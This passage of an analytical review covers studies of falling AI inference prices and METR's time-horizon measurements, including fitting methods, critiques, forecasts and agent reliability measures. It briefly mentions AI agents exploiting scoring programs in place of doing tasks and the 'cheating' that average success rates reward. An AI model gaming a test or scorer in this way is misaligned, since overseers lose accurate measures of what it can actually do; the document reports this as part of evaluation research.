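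Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided this problem by calculating what it cost to run a whole benchmark. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price on offer, which they recovered from archived web pages for April 2024 to November 2025. Then they fitted this equation:

ln(cost) = a + b × ln(s / (1 − s)) + c × t

Here s is the share of correct answers and t is time in years. The cost of reaching a given score falls each year to e^−c times its previous value. The main estimates use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

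| Benchmark | Annual fall, frontier models | 90% range | Annual fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | 1.6-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of AI falls 5- to 10-fold each year. The software estimate is based on 13 data points, and its range is wide enough to include a rise in cost.

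Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the fall came from better algorithms, which here means everything except hardware and competition, including better training data. They used open-weight models, which any company can download and run, so competition keeps prices close to the cost of the computing. The cost of a given score on these models fell about 4.6-fold a year, or a little over threefold after dividing by 1.43 for cheaper hardware. This estimate depends heavily on using only frontier models. With every open-weight model included, the figure drops to 1.9 on AIME and 0.85 on GPQA Diamond (a figure below 1 means that costs rose). The researchers reply that developers of the other models had other goals, such as speed. That is plausible, but it means the threefold figure is an estimate for the best models, not for the industry.

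A more recent report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026, with Luke Emberson), estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. It covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess, and tracks the cheapest way to reach each score, whether by changing the model, the reasoning setting or the number of tokens allowed. The cost fell faster in mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) and more slowly in games (7- to 10-fold).

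### New scores get cheaper fastest

An average such as 13-fold obscures how much the rate depends on how recently a score was first reached. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the cost of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that a company can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. Gundlach and colleagues similarly found that costs fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

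This matters for anyone who extrapolates. Suppose a task costs $100 when a model first manages it, and the rate of decline slows evenly from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over two years:

| | Slowing rate | Constant 13-fold rate |
|---|---|---|
| At first | $100 | $100 |
| After one year | $2.70 | $7.70 |
| After two years | $0.29 | $0.59 |

The constant rate underestimates how fast the price fell in the first two years. After that it overestimates the decline, at 13-fold a year when the actual rate is below fivefold.

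Roodman and Bye's example comes from the fast early phase. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. The cost fell 725-fold, or more than 80-fold a year, which is about six times the average rate.

These are prices, not costs of production. A reader, Nils Lehr, pointed out in a comment under the summary that AI companies make large losses, so their investors may be subsidizing some of the fall in prices. Part of that fall could reverse if the companies later need to make a profit.

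### One market with four price changes

The cheapest price of a fixed score can collapse while customers pay more than before. In this invented market, buyers run 100 tasks a year:

| Model | Score | Price per task, year 1 | Tasks, year 1 | Price per task, year 2 | Tasks, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old small | 60 | $1.00 | 80 | $1.00 | 0 |
| Old large | 80 | $4.00 | 20 | $4.00 | 0 |
| New small | 60 | not yet on sale | 0 | $0.10 | 40 |
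| New large | 90 | not yet on sale | 0 | $5.00 | 60 |

The lowest price for a score of 60 falls from $1.00 to $0.10. The average price paid rises from $1.60 to $3.04 because most buyers have moved to the new large model. A matched-model index, which follows each product's price, doesn't change because neither old model's price changed. A hedonic index, which estimates the price of constant quality from all the listings, falls 53%.

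All four figures are correct. The tenfold drop applies to a company that needs a score of 60 and will switch models to save money. A company that always buys the best model will pay more.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), which used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure, found that open models cost 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence, so users of closed models pay far more than the lowest available price for that level. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their three benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the cost of reaching any given score fell.

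Higher spending also explains part of the rise in scores. Among frontier models on GPQA Diamond, the odds of a correct answer rose 3.7-fold a year, but only twofold with cost held constant. The difference was much smaller on AIME and SWE-bench Verified, perhaps because reinforcement learning had improved models there without making each answer more expensive.

### Zhu's price index

Zhu tried to measure the whole market, as a statistical agency would. The data contain 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models and 4,605 benchmark scores for 782 models, with about 500 models having both. Most of the prices were recovered month by month from archived web pages.

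No single benchmark covers all of these models, so Zhu combined 64 benchmarks into one ability scale using item response theory, which estimates model ability and test difficulty together. Zhu linked older and newer models through ten benchmarks that had been run on both. Zhu then fitted a hedonic equation like the one for processors, with ability in place of the SPEC score, and refitted it over a moving 13-month window because the price premium for extra ability shrank over time.

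Between January 2025 and July 2026, a matched-model price index fell by 7% a year (0.07 in logarithms), while the quality-adjusted index fell by about 40% a year (0.51 in logarithms), with a 95% range of 10% to 59%. The average list price of the models on sale rose 7% a year, but their average ability rose by about one standard deviation a year, an improvement worth 0.58 in logarithms at market prices. Subtracting the 0.07 rise in list prices from 0.58 gives the quality-adjusted fall of 0.51.

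Nearly all of the decline in AI prices came when new models were released, and half of it came in February and September 2025. Cheap new models drove much of the decline in those months. DeepSeek-R1 accounts for 34% of the fall in February, and GPT-5 nano for 43% of the fall in September. The prices of models already on sale hardly changed in those months, so a matched-model index missed the decline.

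The index fell about 55% between January and December 2025, then stayed roughly flat until July 2026. The 40% annual decline therefore averages a steep fall and a flat period, and Zhu warns against using it to forecast.

The first version of the study reported a faster fall, of 0.73 a year. It included August 2026, the only month with prices taken from live web pages instead of archived ones. Of the 295 listings in July, 286 disappeared in August only because the source had changed. The 203 models with prices in both months had a median price change of zero. Zhu removed August after seeing the problem and discloses this. The correction seems right, although it breaks a rule Zhu had set in advance.

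### Six suspect benchmarks

Zhu also checked the ten linking benchmarks for signs that developers had trained newer models on their questions, which would make those models do better on a benchmark than their ability on other tests suggests. The test could be applied to nine of the ten, and six of those behaved differently for models released in different years. Contaminated training data could explain this, but so could other differences between models from different years.

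Removing the six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old order and the new. The rate at which prices fell was much less stable. It also depended on how Zhu handled the uncertainty in each model's estimated ability:

| Treatment of uncertain abilities | Annual fall, all ten benchmarks | Annual fall, six removed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the analysis with 20 plausible values per model | 40% (10% to 59%) | 29% (19% rise to 55% fall) |
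| Pull uncertain estimates towards the average | 53% (35% to 66%) | 30% (0% to 51%) |
| Treat every estimate as exact | 59% (45% to 70%) | 32% (4% to 51%) |

The logarithmic rate falls by more than half under two of the three treatments. It also drops under the first, which Zhu had chosen in advance, but by an amount that chance could explain.

The index can change even when the ranking of models stays the same, because it depends on the distances between them. Abilities of 1, 2 and 3 give the same order as abilities of 1, 2 and 6, but they imply a very different price for each unit of ability. In the bottom row of the table, a model one standard deviation better than another cost 2.7 times as much with all ten benchmarks, but 1.6 times as much without the six. The average improvement in ability was about the same either way, so it translated into a much smaller price cut in the index without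 the six.

This limits Hardt's defence of benchmarks, which was that rankings carry over between tests even when scores don't. Stable rankings are enough for choosing the better of two methods, but a price index has to measure how much better it is. Here, two scales that agreed on almost every ranking gave rates that differed by a factor of two.

The evidence is fairly good that quality-adjusted prices fell faster than the matched-model index. All six central estimates are at least 4.7 times the matched-model rate. But without the suspect benchmarks, none of the three gaps between the two indexes is statistically significant. The size of the decline is much less certain, and Zhu says the data are not enough to determine which treatment is right.

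### Why Zhu's rate is so much lower

Expressed in the same units, the estimates still look incompatible:

| What the estimate follows | Period | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest price per token at a fixed score | late 2021 to early 2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Cheapest cost of reaching a fixed score | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold |
| Cost of running a benchmark at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
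| List price per token at fixed ability, all models | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |
| List price per token of each model already on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07-fold |

Zhu's estimate may differ from those in the top rows partly because it averages over all models, including expensive ones that few people should buy, while those studies follow the cheapest. That can't be the only reason, because Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above a fixed ability, and its price fell only 1.6-fold a year for the median ability of January 2025 and 2.3-fold for the top quarter.

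The age of the ability probably explains some of the rest. Many models already had the median ability in January 2025, so its price was past the early phase of fast decline. The difference in periods also matters, because Zhu's includes the first half of 2026, when prices were flat.

Another reason is that Zhu gives a model that nobody uses the same weight as a popular one. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, the quality-adjusted price fell about sevenfold a year unweighted and 21-fold when weighted by tokens sold. The data come from one marketplace in one year, and the ranges are wide, but the difference shows how much the choice of models matters. Weighting by tokens sold brings Zhu's result within the range of the studies that follow the cheapest model.

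Studies that don't hold model ability fixed tend to find slower price declines. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorted models by market tier and found that token prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, or declines of 47% and 36% a year. By comparison, Roodman's estimate is a 47% decline per quarter.

Zhu tried to price finished tasks by multiplying each model's list price by the tokens it used on a fixed set of tests, but the results were inconclusive. Three versions of the calculation gave annual changes in log price of +0.31, +0.79 and −0.48, and every range included zero. Artificial Analysis had counted the tokens only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to all earlier months. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models on the frontier that Roodman and Emberson traced. Zhu's result is therefore no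 evidence against their 13-fold fall, but it means that nobody has yet shown a decline in the price of a finished task across the whole market, rather than only among its cheapest models.

### The cost of the longest tasks

All of these estimates compare the cost of the same work at different times, but developers are demonstrating progress on increasingly long tasks. METR measures task length by how long a human takes, and a model's 50% time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. If the horizon triples but the cost of reaching it rises tenfold, AI has become more capable but less competitive with human workers on cost.

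Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), argued that the cost of using AI agents may be rising. Ord used a METR chart that plots each model's horizon against the amount it could spend on a task. Dividing the cost of a task at the model's horizon by the task's length gave an hourly rate, which can be compared with a software engineer's $120 an hour.

Extra spending lengthens a model's horizon quickly at first, but later adds almost nothing. Ord marked the point where the hourly rate is lowest and a second point where spending 10% more extends the horizon by only 1%. At that point, doubling the budget makes the horizon about 7% longer.

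The lowest rates ran from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for o3, all well below human pay. Rates were far higher on tasks near the models' limits. Grok 4's rate rose to $13 an hour, and GPT-5's rose from $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour ones. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times as much as a person. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates, both at their cheapest and near their limits.

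Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, but acknowledged that it covered few models. Also, the prices for OpenAI's reasoning models were METR's estimates, based on the more expensive o1.

A 2026 reply used METR's records of individual runs and reached the opposite conclusion. For each model, it divided the cost of successful runs on tasks close to the model's horizon by what a person would have charged. Frontier models cost about 3% of human labour, and that share had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours. The reply also calculated that horizons would have doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months if spending on each task had been limited, whether the limit was 1/4 or 1/32 of human cost.

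The two analyses differ mainly in what they count as the cost. Ord used the maximum budget per task, and the reply used the money actually spent. GPT-5 solved tasks of one to two hours for a median of $1.29, but its horizon reached that range only with a budget of more than $10 a task. The extra money was spent on much longer tasks, and solving some of those also raises the estimated horizon. Dividing the whole budget by the horizon counts spending on a four-hour task as part of the cost of a two-hour one. The reply estimates that this overstates the median hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model.

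The reply's figure is probably too low because it counts only successes. At the 50% horizon, half of all attempts fail. If failures cost as much as successes, each success costs 6% of human pay. If someone must also spot and undo each failure, and this takes a fifth of the time a person would need to do the task, the total rises to 26%, which is still a good price. When the reply included failed runs, costs rose noticeably for o1-preview, o1 and o3, but there was still no upward trend.

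For a company deciding whether to automate tasks short enough for current models, the reply has better evidence, because it covers more models and uses actual spending. Ord's concern is harder to dismiss for record benchmark scores. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Redwood Research separates two reasons for rising bills: models do larger tasks, or they use more computing relative to what a person would charge for the same task. Only the second makes AI less competitive. It must also explain most of the rise that Gundlach and colleagues found in the cost of record scores, because their benchmarks contain the same questions every year. Those costs could keep multiplying for several years and stay below an expert's wage, but not indefinitely.

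To settle the dispute, researchers would need to run successive models in the same harness at the prices customers pay, and record the spending on every attempt, including failures. Ord is right if the cost per success, at a fixed success rate, rises as a share of human pay, and the reply is right if that share stays flat while horizons grow. Researchers would also need to vary the budget, since a single total doesn't show whether half the money would have achieved the same result. METR (2026) suggests reporting how much a score improves with each increase in spending, but warns that the relationship may differ between kinds of work or may not be consistent at all.

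METR has also proposed an "expenditure horizon", which measures in dollars how cost-effectively agents solve problems. The first results came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes them as underwhelming but notes that the newest models could produce different results.

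## METR's time horizon and the success rate it assumes

METR's chart plots the time horizons of leading AI models against their release dates. It has become influential partly because a time horizon of two hours is easier to picture than a benchmark score of 74%. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit the chart with encouraging calls to slow AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

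METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). People usually quote the 50% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Most work requires a higher success rate, and the tasks a model can complete at that rate are much shorter.

### From timed engineers to a fitted curve

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, introduced in January 2026, contains 228 tasks, which range from looking up a fact to training a classifier. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

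METR then pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to complete each task as fast as they can, and times them. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If three engineers take 40, 60 and 90 minutes, the length is 60 minutes, the cube root of 40 × 60 × 90. If a fourth engineer fails, the result doesn't change. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

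Next, the AI attempts each task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff look for runs in which the model exploited the scoring program instead of doing the task, and rescore them. The horizon doesn't account for the AI's own working time or the cost of its attempts. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

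p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

Here p is the probability of success and t is the time the task takes a human. The left side is the odds of success. When t equals h, the odds are even, so h is the 50% horizon. The exponent β sets how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. If β is 1, doubling t halves the odds.

METR bases its time horizon on self-contained technical tasks and measures how long they take people who are new to the project. It warns that an employee who already knows the code would often be faster, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do an experienced engineer's daily work.

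### What the 50% choice does

Suppose a model has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of human working time. Its success rate then halves with each additional h minutes, as in radioactive decay:

p = 0.5^(t/h), so t = h × log₂(1/p)

The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, because log₂(1/0.8) is 0.32. The 99% horizon is 0.014 times the 50% horizon.

When METR published GPT-5's time horizons, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The first two columns of lengths below assume a constant failure rate. The last column uses the logistic curve that passes through both of METR's figures (β = 0.81).

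| Success rate | Share of 50% horizon, constant failure rate | GPT-5, constant failure rate | GPT-5, logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 0.32 | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 0.15 | 21 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 0.014 | 2 minutes | 29 seconds |

GPT-5's time horizon fell more steeply between the 50% and 80% success rates than a constant failure rate predicts. Its 80% horizon was 0.18 times its 50% horizon. For OpenAI's o3, the ratio was 0.22 (20 minutes compared with 92). The same shallow curve of success rate against task length gives GPT-5 a better chance on long tasks, about 25% on a nine-hour task compared with 7% at a constant failure rate.

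A likely reason is that tasks of equal length are not equally hard for an AI. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A hypothetical model's success rate might halve with every ten hours of task length on half of its tasks, and with every 30 minutes on the other half. Over all the tasks, its 50% horizon would be 97 minutes and its 80% horizon 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.21. The failure rate is constant within each half, but the hard tasks pull the average below 80% early, and the easy tasks then slow its decline.

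This comparison doesn't rule out a constant failure rate for a single kind of task. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both curves to results on a collection of mathematical programming problems. The two curves gave nearly the same ranking of models and horizons of the same order of magnitude.

The bottom row of the table is an extrapolation, and METR declines to publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, nearly all of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the measurement. If 2% of the short tasks were broken, even a perfect model would never reach 99% on them.

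### Why both horizons can double at the same rate

In METR's formula, the odds at 80% success are 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon equals the 50% horizon times 4^(−1/β). If β is the same for every model, so is this factor. Both horizons therefore double in the same time and form parallel lines on a logarithmic chart.

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons can be read as a delay. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon, or about 2.5 doublings. If horizons double every 3.6 months, models will take about nine months to reach 80% reliability on tasks they now complete 50% of the time. For 99% reliability, the same curve implies about eight doublings, or almost two and a half years. Even if METR's growth rate is right, a company that needs near-certain results can therefore expect to wait much longer than the headline 50% horizon suggests.

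There is decent evidence that β is roughly constant across AIs. METR finds very similar trends in time horizon at 50% and 80% success rates. Nguyen and Fithian tested a version of the model with one β for all AIs, which METR's Alexander Barry had tried first. It predicted unseen results better than the version with a separate β for each AI on 11 of 12 measures.

Individual models can still depart from the pattern. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14 hours 30 minutes at a 50% success rate and 63 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.07. Its 50% horizon was more than six times as long as GPT-5's, while its 80% horizon was 2.5 times as long. The two models' figures come from different versions of the task suite, and METR corrected a fitting error the following month, so the difference is weak evidence that reliability is lagging. But anyone forecasting work that needs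 80% reliability should extrapolate the 80% series.

### A suite without enough long tasks

In March 2025, METR originally estimated that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

Time Horizon 1.1 gave similar results. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a doubling time of 196 days for 2019–2025 (95% range 162 to 223) and 131 days since 2023 (107 to 161), or growth of 3.6-fold and 6.9-fold a year. The estimated growth rate therefore depends heavily on the period chosen. METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models on the new suite, and most of the results fell within the earlier confidence intervals.

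METR's task suite had few long tasks. In December 2025, *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only six tasks seemed to fall between two and four hours when METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and that most of them came from cybersecurity contests. A developer could therefore lengthen a model's time horizon by training it on such contests, without making it better at software engineering in general.

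METR added longer tasks in version 1.1, but models soon solved most of those too. Opus 4.6 succeeded at least once on 14 of the 19 tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. With so few failures on long tasks, METR had almost no data to show the task length at which the model's success rate fell to 50%, and the 95% confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

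### The November 2026 update

METR updated its chart on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) announced the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work relevant to AI research.

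Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold a year. The doubling time is about 110 days, just inside the range METR had already estimated for the period since 2023, so this alone doesn't show that progress has sped up further.

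Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of developers' computing. There was no sign of a slowdown by November, which counts against that prediction.

Models did less well where success depends on judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and the researchers who scored the designs considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. They did improve at designing evaluations, however. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier models were "clearly below" it.

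Measurements on the longer suite are weaker. Human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, because timing several engineers for a week on each task would be very expensive. The suite also has few judgment tasks, so METR can't say how fast models are improving on them. METR's Matt Putz called such tasks "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and expects their trends to remain hard to establish.

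Company data suggest a large gap between test tasks and ordinary work. That same week, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks its employees gave them than on METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. At 80% success, OpenAI's real-world horizon was about 16 minutes, while the extrapolated horizon was roughly nine hours, or 33 times as long. Google's was about nine minutes, while the extrapolated horizon was roughly six hours, or 41 times as long.

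Those ratios probably exaggerate METR's error. Naam's comparison uses horizons predicted from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index, not METR's measurements of the same models, and the companies' tasks and ways of estimating human time differ from METR's. But one would expect an error in this direction, because METR had earlier found that agents did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check. The week-long horizon is best read as applying to work that a program can score.

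### Uneven steps in task length

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, questioned whether equal steps on METR's chart are equally large improvements. In its formula, METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes the task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 AIs, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time.

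Difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. An AI that can do 3-minute tasks can therefore do many 30-minute ones. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is a much bigger improvement than going from 3 minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on the chart.

To test the new curve, they held back a fifth of the task families at a time and used the rest to predict the results on that fifth. The new curve predicted better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures, but for most individual AIs the difference was too small to be conclusive. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly those of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves were nearly the same.

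This criticism therefore weakens the chart's account of 2023 and 2024 more than its account of the recent trend, and even for those earlier years the effect is limited. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each AI's estimated ability without converting it to minutes, the points matched METR's horizons almost perfectly after rescaling (an R² of 0.996). METR's chart appears to track ability well, but some of its labels in minutes are wrong. The flat stretch probably also makes 80% horizons less precise, because a small change in success rate there moves the horizon a long way, and the 80% horizons of GPT-5 and o3 both lie inside it.

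Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential, but they warn that the relationship between task length and difficulty for AI may not hold steady for tasks longer than those in the old suite. If week-long tasks turn out to be little harder for AI than day-long ones, horizons will rise sharply without much improvement in the models. If they are much harder, horizons will stall while the models keep improving.

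Gregory Lewis makes a more general objection in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, from August 2026. He argues that no measure of AI ability has a unit that represents the same amount anywhere on the scale, as a degree Celsius does for warming, so whether ability is growing "exponentially" depends on the scale chosen. This is right about ability in the abstract, but it matters less to an employer deciding which tasks to hand over to AI, because hours of work have a practical meaning even if the first and tenth hours are not equally hard to gain.

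### Errors in the human times

METR fits its curve as if the time a human takes on each task were known exactly, although that time may come from a handful of attempts or from a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carries the uncertainty in these times through the whole calculation.

| Change to the analysis | Effect |
|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in human times | confidence intervals for horizons 14% wider |
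| Count people's failed attempts | horizons 28–47% longer |
| Shift all human times by the typical spread between people | horizons 2.3 times as long or as short |
| Any variation tested | doubling time changes by less than 10% |

The doubling time is robust to a consistent error in task lengths. If METR's engineers were all half as fast as the typical engineers it assumed, every task and every horizon would look twice as long. The ratio between any two models' horizons would stay the same, so the doubling time would too.

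METR averages only the successful attempts when it estimates how long a task takes people. If two engineers finish in an hour and a third gives up after three hours, the one-hour label understates the task's difficulty, and therefore what an AI achieves by completing it. METR also cautions that people who know a project better would need less time than its contractors did, so the labels could instead overstate difficulty.

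A 2.3-fold error in the time horizon is only 1.2 doublings, so at one doubling every 3.6 months, it shifts the date at which a model reaches a given horizon by a little over four months. An error in the growth rate would soon matter more for predicting when AI will manage month-long tasks.

ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given harder tasks to better engineers, which could bias the growth rate. METR has not published the data needed to test this. If the people timed on ten-hour tasks were twice as fast as those timed on one-hour tasks, METR would have recorded tenfold growth when a model moved from the short tasks to the long ones, but timing the same people on both would have shown 20-fold growth.

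### A curve that levels off

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, published in February, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued that the exponential growth in time horizons might be about to end. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. Such a curve rises ever faster until an inflection point, then slows and levels off. They placed the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper was published.

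The curve fitted the data much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. Their curve has three adjustable parameters, one more than METR's. They also fitted it by minimising errors in the horizon, so the few longest horizons dominate the fit. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a doubling from 2 to 4 minutes the same weight as one from 2 to 4 hours. Finally, Ge and colleagues tested their curve on the same AI models they had used to fit it.

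Later models provide a better test. An S-curve of this type levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. Around June 2025, the longest horizons were between 92 minutes (o3, released in April) and 110 minutes (Grok 4, released in July), which implies a ceiling of three to four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 and not among the 15 models, had a horizon of about five hours. For Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, even the bottom of the confidence interval was above the ceiling. By November 2026, the leading horizon was roughly ten times the ceiling, a gap far too large for errors in human times to explain.

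Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, which multiplies a system's basic ability by a boost from reasoning to get its horizon. Each factor follows its own S-curve, and they dated the inflection points to November 2024 for basic ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened. The flattening has not happened either. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's level, as in METR's original trend, it would have reached about seven hours by July. Opus 4.6 had already passed that in February, so progress was faster than both the S-curves and the exponential they were meant to correct.

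Ge and colleagues' more durable point is that a good fit to past data doesn't show when growth will slow. METR gives much the same reason for not fitting S-curves. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data produce wildly different ceilings. Ge and colleagues presented their curve as a plausible alternative, and their explanation allows for continued growth if another advance comes after reasoning, but on the evidence since February their curve was the worse forecast.

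### Cotra's forecast for 2026

The chart is hard to use even for a specialist such as Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR. When Cotra made a prediction on 14 January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Opus 4.5. Cotra expected the long-run trend to bring it to just under 20 hours by the end of the year, but raised the median forecast to 24 hours because growth might have sped up. Cotra gave a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40.

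Within weeks, METR had tested Opus 4.6, and its estimate, as corrected in March, was about 12 hours. Going from 5 hours to 24 takes 2.3 doublings, and Opus 4.6 achieved almost 1.3 of them two and a half months after its predecessor. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote on 5 March that the January forecast already seemed "much too conservative" and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

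Cotra put little trust in the 12-hour figure because its confidence interval was huge. Cotra found it more persuasive that the model had solved 14 of 19 long tasks, and that agents had written a C compiler and moved a large game to a new platform in projects outside METR's suite. This is a sensible way to use a saturated benchmark, since the record of which tasks a model completed is still informative when the fitted number becomes unreliable.

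In November, METR reported a time horizon of a working week, or about 40 hours, which GPT-6 Astra had reached by the autumn. That was the top of Cotra's central range in January. If a model had a 40-hour horizon in September and the trend continued, the longest horizon would be about 80 hours at the end of December. The March guess would then be slightly too high, and the January median would be too low by a factor of more than three. Both comparisons depend on estimates of how long the tasks take humans.

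Most of the January error came from the choice of trend. Starting from the same five hours, METR's doubling time for 2019–2025 gives about 20 hours at the end of 2026, while its doubling time since 2023 gives about 40. Cotra knew of the faster rate but adjusted only slightly towards it. Averaging over a long period makes a forecast less sensitive to a few unusual models, but here it also hid a real change of pace. Publishing both projections, with a probability for each, would have shown readers how much the forecast depended on the choice of trend.

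Cotra also doubts that the time horizon will remain meaningful for tasks of many weeks. Nobody can usefully split an hour of debugging among several people, because each step depends on the last, but a team can divide a month-long project into parts and write down how they fit together. METR already excludes work that splits trivially, so it counts solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. If most large software projects are collections of shorter tasks, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size, and a longer horizon would add little.

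Cotra thinks dividing long projects into smaller pieces probably won't work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months and require understanding the whole project. A METR colleague has suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. A project that 50 people could finish in a week would then count as a week's work, even if it would take one person a year.

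## AI agents: repeated success, shortcuts and usable work

METR's headline time horizon is based on a 50% success rate, but an agent that works through a long project as a series of shorter tasks has to succeed at nearly all of them. If a project has 20 tasks and the agent has a 95% chance of success at each, its chance of completing all 20 is 36%.

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent can repeat its successes. It can also give full credit for cheating and for code that passes its tests but that no software team would accept.

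### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers use two measures of repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k tries, and pass^k is the chance of success in all k. If the chance of success is p and the tries are independent:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task on each independent try, it has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries (pass@5) but only a 33% chance of succeeding in all five (pass^5). A developer could describe the same agent as almost perfect using pass@5, or as failing about two times in three using pass^5, which counts any failed try as a failure.

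Tries are rarely independent, because some tasks are harder than others. These two invented agents both average 80%:

| | One try | Pass@5 | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A: 80% chance on every task | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
| Agent B: always solves 80% of tasks, never the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Agent A suits a mathematician who has a program that checks proofs, since at least one of five attempts will almost always be correct. It would be a bad choice for issuing refunds unattended. Agent B could do that job if its owner knew which requests not to give it.

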